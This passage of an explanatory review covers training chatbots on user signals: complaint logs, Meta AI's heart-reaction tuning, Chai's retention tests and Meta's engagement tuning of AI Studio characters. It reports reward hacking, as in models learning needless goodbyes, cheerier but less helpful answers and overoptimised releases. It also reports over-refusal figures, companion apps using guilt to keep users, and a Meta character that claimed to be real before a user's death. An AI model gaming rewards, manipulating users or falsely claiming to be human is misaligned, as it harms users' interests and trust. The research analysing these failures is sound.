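The case for unspoken requirements is the strongest of these, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues add to it. Before their experiment, they used a model to identify which real complaints would apply to anyone asking the same question. Only 47.9 percent qualified, and they filtered out the rest, which Liu's team had not done. The discarded complaints might still help a model adapt to the people who made them, but they are poor training material for a model that everyone shares.

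### What logs leave out

Many users who get a bad answer don't say so. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine 100,000 English WildChat conversations and found some kind of failure in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12 percent were clearly visible. Common patterns included users leaving and users accepting a confident wrong answer.

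Nearly two thirds of the conversations had only one user message, which leaves little room for a complaint. Among longer conversations, 50 percent of failures were silent. Claude's labels agreed with GPT-5.4's 94 percent of the time, but people might not see the same failures. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single prompts and found fewer failures, most of them still silent. Since no user replied to those answers, the result is weak evidence of how often people complain today. Even so, if half of the failures in longer conversations leave no trace in the user's messages, a model trained on complaints learns nothing from those failures.

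A log holds only the answers the model gave, so a complaint shows that a user disliked one answer, not that any particular alternative would have been better. The closest thing to a comparison is a conversation in which the user rejects one answer and accepts the next, and Wang, Li and colleagues found only 491 of these among 88,920 conversations. Even then, a second attempt is not reliably better. On LMSYS, a reward model given the complaint scored the original chatbot's second answer above its first only 58 percent of the time. The logs also come from models that are now years old. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) likewise trained on a fixed set of conversations, and it predicts much larger gains if a model in use learns continually from its own conversations.

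A log also doesn't record whether a complaint was justified. Some of the complaints Peng and colleagues found were about correct refusals. They had a language model look for these and changed about 572 labels, or 0.3 percent of their training data. The changes raised their smaller reward model's score from 28.5 to 90.4 percent on test questions where refusing was right. But they lowered its score from 97.0 to 72.0 percent on harmless questions, where it became more inclined to favour needless refusals.

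## A live test at Meta AI of training on heart reactions

To learn how people will react to a model trained on an old chatbot's logs, a company has to let people use the model. Han and colleagues did this with Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. They tuned a version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, to earn more heart emojis. Users gave it more hearts, but it also learned to say goodbye too often.

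### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a response to add a heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and associated with users coming back. Only about 0.1 percent of responses get a heart, but Meta AI has so much traffic that this still produces many hearts.

The team compared the signals by examining how new users' reactions on their first day related to whether they were active 8 to 14 days later. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor while holding others constant. The odds of retention are the probability that a user stays divided by the probability that the user leaves. When the share of responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 1.08 times as high. If 30 percent of users normally stayed, that would correspond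 to 31.6 percent staying. For the same increase in the share of responses with a thumbs-up, the odds were 1.05 times as high, and for thumbs-down they were 0.93 times as high.

Hearts had the strongest positive association with retention, which is one reason the team chose them. But 10 percentage points is about a hundred times the average rate of hearts. A new user who gets ten responses and gives one a heart is at 10 percent, so the regression largely compares people who gave a heart on their first day with the great majority who gave none.

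That comparison cannot show that people come back because they liked the responses. Someone who enjoys talking to chatbots is more likely both to leave a heart and to return the next week, whatever the model writes. The team controlled for the number of prompts and image requests on the first day, which removes some differences in activity but not in temperament or free time.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 specialists from online platforms and universities broadly expected this kind of bias when companies predict long-term use from short-term behaviour. The paper cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Specialists from two organisations reported that biased predictors can still lead to sensible launch decisions,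 but those organisations had compared their predictors with long-term results from A/B tests.

### Turning rare reactions into a reward

The reward model began as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The researchers replaced its output layer with one that gives a single probability, then trained it on a million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label for whether the response got a heart. The team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 percent, or 100,000, compared with only about 1,000 in a random sample of the same size.

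A model trained on this mixture overestimates how often people give hearts. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, discuss a formula that converts such a score $s$ back into a real rate $p$:

$$p = \frac{s\,k}{1 - s + s\,k}$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of responses without hearts that remain in the training data for each response with one. Real traffic has 999 responses without hearts for every response with one, and the training data has 9, so $k$ is 9/999, or about 0.009. A score of 0.5, which would seem to suggest an even chance of a heart, therefore corresponds to a real rate of about 0.9 percent, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to 7.5 percent. The formula assumes that the model fits its training mixture well. The conversion never changes the order of two scores, so a developer can skip it when choosing the best of several responses.

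On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a response with a heart above one without about 85 percent of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with response length (0.10). Users often gave hearts to factual answers they seemed to consider correct, but the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone and style.

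A heart applies to a single response, so the team tested whether a reward model trained on single-response labels could choose between two responses to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A model trained on these labels was about 3 percent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

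This test was easier than learning from heart reactions. The team chose at random which response to keep, so the prompt gave no clue to the label, whereas in real traffic the topic does.

### Training with three rewards

The policy was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. To combine its rewards, the team adapted a framework that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, had designed to balance conflicting goals and limit reward hacking. One reward model predicted which answers annotators would find more helpful, another penalised unsafe answers, and the third predicted hearts. If $H$, $S$ and $L$ are the policy's average helpfulness, safety and heart rewards, the combined objective is roughly

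$$J(\pi) = 0.7\,H(\pi) + 0.3\,S(\pi) + w\,L(\pi)$$

The researchers trained a baseline version with $w$ at 0, a moderate one at 0.1 and an aggressive one at 0.3. Hearts therefore made up 0, 9 and 23 percent of the total weight.

The team trained by rejection sampling, keeping the best of four responses to each prompt. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes the basic form of this method, in which the current policy always writes the candidates. Picking the best of four once can make a response at most four times as likely. But the team ran about 10,000 training steps with 128 examples in each, so even a slight preference could build up. They added a KL penalty to limit this drift.

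Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The heart model scored responses to prompts from real users, the safety model scored responses to prompts meant to provoke harm, and the helpfulness model scored responses to instructions and reasoning problems. A needless goodbye to a real user could therefore get a high heart score with no penalty from the helpfulness model. Helpfulness training could discourage such goodbyes only indirectly, through what the policy learned from other prompts.

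### Predicting hearts before release

Meta also wanted to use the heart model to screen new versions before release. The researchers took ten earlier models not trained to earn hearts, had each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared their average heart scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end.

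The score could stop predicting heart reactions once a policy is trained to raise it, but there is little sign of this in the three versions that Meta tested. The moderate version's average score was 18 percent above the baseline's, and its rate of heart reactions in the live test was 9.7 percent higher. For the aggressive version, the increases were 33 and 28 percent. Both versions' scores rose more than their heart reactions did, but the differences were within the live test's margins of error.

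Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to block releases that would reduce hearts, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy, instruction-following and safety. Used alone, the score would give too much weight to a positive tone. They could predict several other user signals equally well, but they caution that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict.

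### What changed for users

In the live test, Meta assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with the team's offline evaluations. A false refusal is one where the model should have answered.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses (live) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
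| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains of 9.7 and 28 percent amount to 97 and 280 extra hearts per million responses. More than 99.8 percent of the aggressive version's responses still got no heart. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

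The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Average answer length rose 1 percent in the moderate version and fell 2 percent in the aggressive one, so longer answers do not explain the extra hearts.

The team reports that helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between such scores have meaning. The drops were 0.07 and 0.25 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator comparing answers that far apart would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52 percent of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56 percent of the time. The aggressive version's loss is modest in any one answer but substantial across a whole product.

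Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of a response as the baseline did. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. The researchers saw no such repetition in the moderate version, although it said "bye" nearly three times as often as before.

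The habit came from the training data. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and responses with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy then produced more farewells, even when users had not finished.

However, farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 20,800 more responses per million than the baseline. If each of those had received hearts at twice the average rate, they would have added only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The change in tone probably contributed far more. A developer could therefore remove every misplaced goodbye and keep most of the gain, but would also keep whatever else in the new style drew hearts without helping anyone.

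### How certain the gains are

To calculate the margin of error, the team treated each prompt as an independent trial. With $N$ prompts per version and heart rates $p_t$ and $p_c$ for the tuned and baseline versions, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{N} + \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{N}}$$

With $N$ at one million, the standard error is about 46 hearts per million for the moderate version and 48 for the aggressive one. The 95 percent intervals are gains of 7 to 187 hearts per million for the moderate version and 187 to 374 for the aggressive one.

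But Meta randomised users, not prompts, and one user's prompts are not independent. Some people give hearts freely and others never do. A thousand prompts from a hundred people therefore contain less information than a thousand prompts from a thousand people. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, explain the problem using Microsoft's experiments, which often assign users but count page views. If every user contributes $m$ observations, and $\rho$ measures how alike one user's observations are on a scale from 0 to 1, the true variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

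$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

The moderate version's gain is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only if this factor is below about 1.17. With ten prompts per user, a $\rho$ of 0.02 would make the gain insignificant. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant until the factor reached about 9, which would require a $\rho$ of almost 0.9 with ten prompts per user.

In a simulation in which some users were much more active than others, Deng and colleagues found that the simple method gave a standard error of 0.0052 when the true value was 0.0090. If Meta's errors were understated by the same proportion, the moderate version's result could range from a loss of about 60 hearts per million to a gain of about 250, and the aggressive version's gain would be between about 120 and 440. Heart reactions may be more or less concentrated among a few users than the clicks in that simulation,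 but the larger gain is very probably real and the smaller one is uncertain. Meta could settle this by recalculating the errors with users as the unit of analysis.

The metric is also ambiguous, because hearts per response can go up when people give more hearts or when they exchange fewer messages. A model that ends conversations early might cause the second. If users gave as many hearts as before but received 22 percent fewer responses, the rate would rise by 28 percent. Counting hearts per user would distinguish the two explanations.

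More fundamentally, the team used hearts both to train the model and to measure success. The aggressive version's result is good evidence that the method can change a chosen signal in a live product. But it is unclear whether hearts still indicate satisfaction after training, because the tuned model says goodbye and cheers people up in situations where the old one did not.

The retention figures do not close this gap. Even if hearts caused people to stay at the rate estimated in the regression, 280 extra hearts per million responses would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02 percent. The effect could be larger if each heart represents many pleased users who never press the button, or negative if people tire of the new tone. Only a direct measurement of retention would show the actual effect.

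### Chai's earlier tests of who came back

Two years earlier, a smaller company, Chai Research, had made that measurement. Its app lets people talk to chatbots designed as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company trained reward models on users' behaviour and checked whether new users were still using the app a month later.

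Chai's chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels. The company left it unchanged and used a reward model to choose its replies. The chatbot wrote four responses, and the user saw the one with the highest score. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the response without asking for a new one, and a third both together. Chai randomly assigned new users to one of these or to a version without a reward model, and followed them for 30 days. The table gives the changes relative to the version without a reward model.

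| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of responses regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one trained to predict continuation lengthened conversations most but raised retention least, so choosing by conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention. Training to predict both continuation and regeneration raised retention most, but its lead over predicting regeneration alone is within the margins of error, which are about 4.5 points for each retention figure.

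Chai also tried star ratings, and users gave the maximum of four stars to 84 percent of the responses they rated. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, which could be chance, while one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8 percent. Irvine and colleagues suggest that avoiding bad responses matters more than seeking top ratings. Like a top rating, a heart marks only responses that someone especially liked and doesn't show how bad the others were. The comparison is loose, though, because top ratings were common on Chai and hearts are rare on Meta AI.

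All three of Chai's versions improved both conversation length and retention, so the short-term measure at least predicted the direction of the long-term effect. The specialists whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted say this is usual. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as two-month results in 95 percent of cases. The exceptions often involve content quality. When Facebook switched off some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were slightly more active after a month but less active after two years. Training that makes a chatbot warmer in tone but less helpful may be another exception, in which case even a 30-day test could be too short.

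Retention is still a company's measure of success. It captures more than a heart reaction does, because people must choose to come back, but they may return out of habit or loneliness as well as for the chatbot's usefulness.

### Proposed remedies

To limit reward hacking, Han and colleagues trained with several weights and compared the results. They considered the moderate version a good balance because it kept much of the increase in heart score with only a small loss of helpfulness. A lower weight slows reward hacking but does not remove the reason for it, since farewells still score well. Meta's team for character chatbots later decided not to optimise user-signal models directly, whereas OpenAI included thumbs ratings in ChatGPT's rewards.

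Another proposal is to replace the weighted sum with a condition that every response must meet. The policy would seek hearts only among responses that the helpfulness model scores above some threshold $c$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{heart}}(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\text{help}}(x,y) \ge c$$

Suppose a user says hello. A cheerful goodbye scores 0.05 for hearts and 0.4 for helpfulness, while an offer of help scores 0.02 and 1.5. With the helpfulness threshold $c$ at 1.0, the goodbye is ruled out regardless of its hearts score. If the user had just said goodnight, the helpfulness model should score the same farewell highly enough to allow it. This method addresses the weakness of using separate prompts, because both reward models would judge the same response. However, it depends on the helpfulness model giving misplaced farewells low scores, and it does not reward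 the policy for helpfulness above the threshold. The team did not test it.

They also suggest larger reward models that reason before scoring, and cleaner training data. These could teach the reward model that users rarely give a heart to a goodbye in mid-conversation. Neither would help where users actually like something that is bad for them.

The researchers also want better ways to find out what training has changed. They discovered the farewells by reading examples and measured the change in tone with a separate classifier, a process that is slow and can miss subtler effects. In ordinary preference training, a developer knows roughly what to look for because people write the standard that raters apply, but nobody at Meta had written down what deserves a heart.

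Finally, they propose learning from a wider range of signals, including retention and trust. Chai's results support combining signals, since its best version used two. But retention takes weeks to observe and depends on many responses, so it would be hard to train a reward model to identify which ones made someone stay. It may be more practical to keep retention out of training and use it as an independent check on the finished model.

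## Fifteen rounds of tuning Meta's character chatbots for engagement

The heart-reaction experiment covered one round of tuning. Another team at Meta tuned its models fifteen times and tested eleven of the versions on live users, so its results also show how well a reward continues to work as the model changes.

The models run AI Studio, where people could create a chatbot character by choosing its name, personality and tone. Meta launched it in the United States on July 29, 2024 (Meta, 2024). Early characters included a chef's guide to local dining customs and a dog that offered affirmations. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, but existing ones remain in use.

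Nie and colleagues put each release after the launch through the full cycle of traffic sampling, annotation, training and a seven-day A/B test. Annotators' preferences were the main reward in training. The released models have 70 billion parameters. The team also trained 405-billion-parameter versions and used some of their responses as training examples for the smaller models.

### How the team measured engagement

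Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ engaged with the product in period $d$ of the test week, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ users and $D$ periods, engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}\right)$$

Engagement depth uses $S_i$, a user's total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent. It averages over only those users who engaged at all:

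$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

Suppose four users get the current version and four similar users get a new one, and each period is a day:

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 7 days, 140 messages | 7 days, 140 messages |
| Second user | 2 days, 20 messages | 4 days, 40 messages |
| Third user | 1 day, 8 messages | Not active |
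| Fourth user | Not active | Not active |
| Breadth | 10/28 = 36% | 11/28 = 39% |
| Depth | 168/3 = 56 messages | 180/2 = 90 messages |

The new version raises breadth by 10 percent and depth by 61 percent, but fewer people use it and total messages grow by only 7 percent. Depth can rise simply because light users leave. Publishing the share of each group that engaged at all would show whether this happened in Meta's tests.

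The team calculated margins of error from each user's total for the week. Unlike the margins in the heart-reaction test, these take into account that one person's messages tend to be alike.

### What the versions achieved

Before the launch, the team relied mostly on raters, who chatted with two versions at once and picked the better response at each turn. They preferred each version from V2 through V7 to the one before it, but only 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time. The reward model scored these versions above their predecessors 53.6 to 57.6 percent of the time, so it was already overstating the improvement. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, raters preferred V3 in 37.4 percent of comparisons and V7 in 46.2 percent. Small live tests of V2, V3 and V4 also showed gains, though some were within the margin of error.

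Meta ran larger tests on the eight versions after the launch. A win rate here is how often the reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's, on prompts either from users or from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
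| V9 | September 2024 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight releases improved both breadth and depth. Their detailed figures show that seven improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, because V8's breadth fell slightly, within the margin of error. V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved both metrics by more than the margin of error.

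Some of the gains came from new features rather than better conversation. In V9, characters began to draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent, about as much as the whole release did. In V10, they began to add pictures without being asked, which the team considers the main reason for that version's gain.

If each release was tested against the one before it and every gain lasted, the eight releases together would have raised breadth by about 21 percent and depth by about 74 percent. But a seven-day test can't distinguish a lasting improvement from the appeal of something new. Overall engagement grew over the period, though the team says model updates were not the only cause. Keeping a small group of users on V7 throughout would have measured the combined effect directly.

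### Why V12 failed

The reward model gave V12 a win rate of 70.7 percent on user prompts but scored it below the previous version on internal prompts. With live users, V12 left breadth unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9 percent, just outside the margin of error. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, in which reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably.

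The second preference model, which Meta kept for evaluation, also favoured V12 on user prompts, 66.8 percent of the time. Both models were trained on preferences from the same pool of annotators, so they probably shared many weaknesses. The warning came from testing on different prompts rather than from scoring with a different model.

The team then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65 percent, and ideally be about 60 percent. The team also treats a large gap between user and internal prompts as a sign of trouble.

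The results support the second rule better than the first. V11 and V14 exceeded 65 percent on user prompts, yet both were among the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues say that V13 to V15 all kept to the limit, but V14's rate was 68.1 percent. The gap between the two kinds of prompt was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and less than 6 for every other release. V8 and V12 were the only versions with an internal win rate below 50 percent, and the only ones to decline on either metric. With only one clear failure, the results are not enough to set a precise threshold.

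A high win rate also did not predict a large gain. Across the eight releases, the correlation between the win rate on user prompts and the change in depth is only about 0.1. With eight data points this estimate is very rough, but the team still needed the live tests.

### Why user signals stayed out of reinforcement learning

The team tried five user signals and found only two consistent enough to use: whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. In a small study, models that predicted these signals largely agreed with the preference model, and their scores trended upwards from V7 to V12. Those scores apparently showed no clear sign of a problem with V12 either.

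The team decided not to use these models as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons. One reason is that feedback can be delayed. If a user asks for a birthday poem, a good first reply might be to ask whose birthday it is. Users seldom give that question a thumbs-up, but they may give one to the finished poem. A model trained on thumbs-ups therefore learns to give a long answer instead of asking a useful question.

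Friendly endings cause the same problem that heart reactions did at Meta AI, because users often give a thumbs-up as they leave.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can do fairly well just by recognising the activity.

Finally, a user's rating of a reply also reflects the earlier conversation. Someone who has enjoyed ten replies may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre eleventh. The team found that its models relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply.

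The team instead used the two signals as extra scores when ranking responses for rejection sampling. This limits the damage because rejection sampling can only choose among responses that existing models have written, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the model as long as the score rises.

### How quickly prompts and verdicts go out of date

The team trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions, and compared them in a live test. The model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. Each prompt includes the conversation so far, so older prompts contain older models' replies, and a model trained on them learns to continue conversations it would no longer have.

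The reward models went out of date too. Annotators' comparisons came in batches, and the team tested each reward model on later batches. The September 2024 model chose the annotators' preferred response in 60.8 percent of September's interactive comparisons, in which annotators chatted with a character. On the October, November and December batches, its accuracy was 50.3, 50.0 and 51.3 percent, about the same as chance. It did slightly better on comparisons from stored conversations, at 56 to 58 percent.

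Retraining with each new batch raised accuracy on that batch's interactive comparisons to between 63 and 67 percent, with little or no loss on earlier batches. Nie and colleagues attribute the weak results on later interactive data to changes in live conversation. Whatever the cause, a month-old reward model may give almost no guidance on current conversations.

Some of the remaining error arises because annotators disagree. To study this, the team had three people judge each pair and built three training sets: one with only unanimous verdicts, one with every verdict, and one with a single verdict per pair, chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of the preference model that scores each response separately.

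| Training data | Tested on single verdicts | Tested on unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None of these verdicts | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous verdicts | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| Every verdict | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random verdict per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on single verdicts worked as well as training on unanimous ones, presumably because the errors in single verdicts largely cancelled out. But a test based on single verdicts hid most of the improvement, so a developer with a limited budget could pay for one verdict per training pair and several per test pair. The team warns that this may not hold for factual questions, where an answer can be wrong even if opinions vary.

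Another live test compared two training algorithms. Online DPO learns from pairs of the policy's own fresh responses, one preferred and one rejected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt. In its usual form, each response has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

If four responses score 4, 3, 1 and 0, their advantages are about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. A single pair made from the best and worst would give the model no information about the middle two. In the A/B test, GRPO gave 1.52 percent more breadth than online DPO. Nie and colleagues still consider several other design choices more important than the algorithm.

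One such choice is which prompts to train on. The team selected prompts whose responses varied most in score. Developers often select those with the lowest average reward, assuming they are the hardest, but a preference model's scores are not comparable between prompts. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. Selecting by average score also included four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, which would have unintentionally tuned the product towards romance.

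### Habits of style

To catch unwanted habits early, the team tracks what it calls artefact features, such as the number of emoji, the length of a response or phrases like "I feel like". It compares these features between responses that annotators chose and rejected, and between those that rejection sampling kept and discarded. A feature that is much more common in the chosen or kept responses could spread in the next round. The team also checks the model's output after each training stage to see which stage changed it.

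The models still overused some phrases. At one stage, "OMG" appeared in 4.1 percent of responses and "mind blown" in 3.2 percent. The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training data and prompts, which cut their use in live traffic by 60 percent. The models also sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English responses higher. New preference data helped correct this, and by V15 the model replied to Hindi messages in Hindi 86 percent of the time, up from 62 percent in V13.

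Hiding a feature from the reward model does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In one experiment, the team removed all emoji from responses before scoring them, but the average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to models copying the style of earlier turns, which contained emoji. Another possible explanation is that enthusiastic responses score better and also tend to contain emoji. Removing emoji from the earlier turns as well would help separate the two effects.

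The team says it found excessive emoji in V11 and V12 through monitoring and then corrected the problem. However, its full results show emoji in about 16 percent of those versions' responses, compared with more than 20 percent in every version up to V8. The two findings may come from different sets of prompts.

### The cost to general ability

The characters began as Llama 3.1 70B. The team mixed some of Llama's original training data into its own to preserve general ability. V7, the version ready at launch, had nevertheless lost a good deal of it:

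| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

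The large losses on MATH and MBPP appeared before the public launch, so the later use of large-scale public traffic did not cause them. By V14, the model had recovered on most tests, but its MBPP score had fallen by another 11 points. This may not matter much for AI Studio, since few people ask a role-play character to write a program, but it would matter for a general assistant tuned in the same way.

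The model also improved in ways that more clearly help users than a rise in engagement does. Someone who creates a stern history teacher, for example, presumably wants it to stay stern. In chats where testers mildly challenged a character, the share of responses that broke its instructions fell from 26.6 percent in V2 to 5.8 percent in V8. Needless refusals on internal prompts fell from 19.6 percent in V1 to 14.6 percent in V15.

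### What a week of engagement says about benefit

Nie and colleagues say the product is meant to provide entertainment, social connection and well-being. Engagement is reasonable evidence that users are entertained, since bored users can leave, but it is much weaker evidence of well-being, which the team did not measure.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both appeal and well-being in a randomised trial. They modified Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta's characters came from, to make it either seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

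At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. If the decline was steady, the lead was still almost 10 points after five sessions, so a one-week test would have missed most of the decline. Participants who talked to these versions grew more attached and became more interested in future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health did not improve. These ratings come from a study with scheduled conversations, so usage in a real app might change differently.

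People may also keep talking without enjoying it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 farewells, the chatbot tried to keep the user with guilt, hints of a secret or similar tactics. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased the number of messages after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The study did not include Meta's apps, but Meta's depth metric would count angry messages like any others. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, which a seven-day test could easily miss.

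Evidence over a longer period is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a rival service, and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively tended to spend less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent more time with people tended to have higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between chatbot use and well-being of only −0.02. The study can't show which came first, because it measured all three in the same follow-up survey. People with fewer friends nearby may turn to chatbots more.

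Meta's safeguards mainly concern content and privacy. Automatic classifiers check new characters, users' messages and the model's replies, and reject any that break a safety rule. Reviewers handle uncertain cases, and each new version must pass a test in which people try to provoke unsafe behaviour. The team filters out identifying information before annotation. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) reports that four contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider they saw unredacted personal data more often than on other clients' projects. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see and has rules for handling such data. The contractors' projects may not have included AI Studio.

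Critics of the characters have focused on Meta's rules and incentives. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, the Reuters journalist Horwitz (2025) reported that Meta's internal standards allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children and did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people. Meta said the examples concerning children were errors and removed them. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two people said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, and Meta did not comment on this.

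Horwitz also described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems after a stroke. A Meta character called Big sis Billie told him she was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train in March 2025 and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on the death. A character could say these things to a vulnerable person despite the safeguards, but the case doesn't show whether tuning for engagement made that more likely. In an August 2025 letter, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, the US senator Hawley (2025) demanded that Meta preserve and hand over its records on the rules.

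Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes another Meta effort to increase engagement, a test in which AI Studio characters messaged people who had talked to them before. The project's guidelines listed user retention as an aim. Such messages could raise breadth even if the conversations did not improve.

One specialist in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* accepts that AI companions can be valuable, but argues that companies should not earn more when people spend longer with them, because this rewards addictive design. The specialist also suggests treating time spent as a likely sign of unhealthy use. By that standard, some of the users who raised Meta's depth metric most may also have most needed someone to check on them.

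## Retraining Cursor's coding models within hours of use

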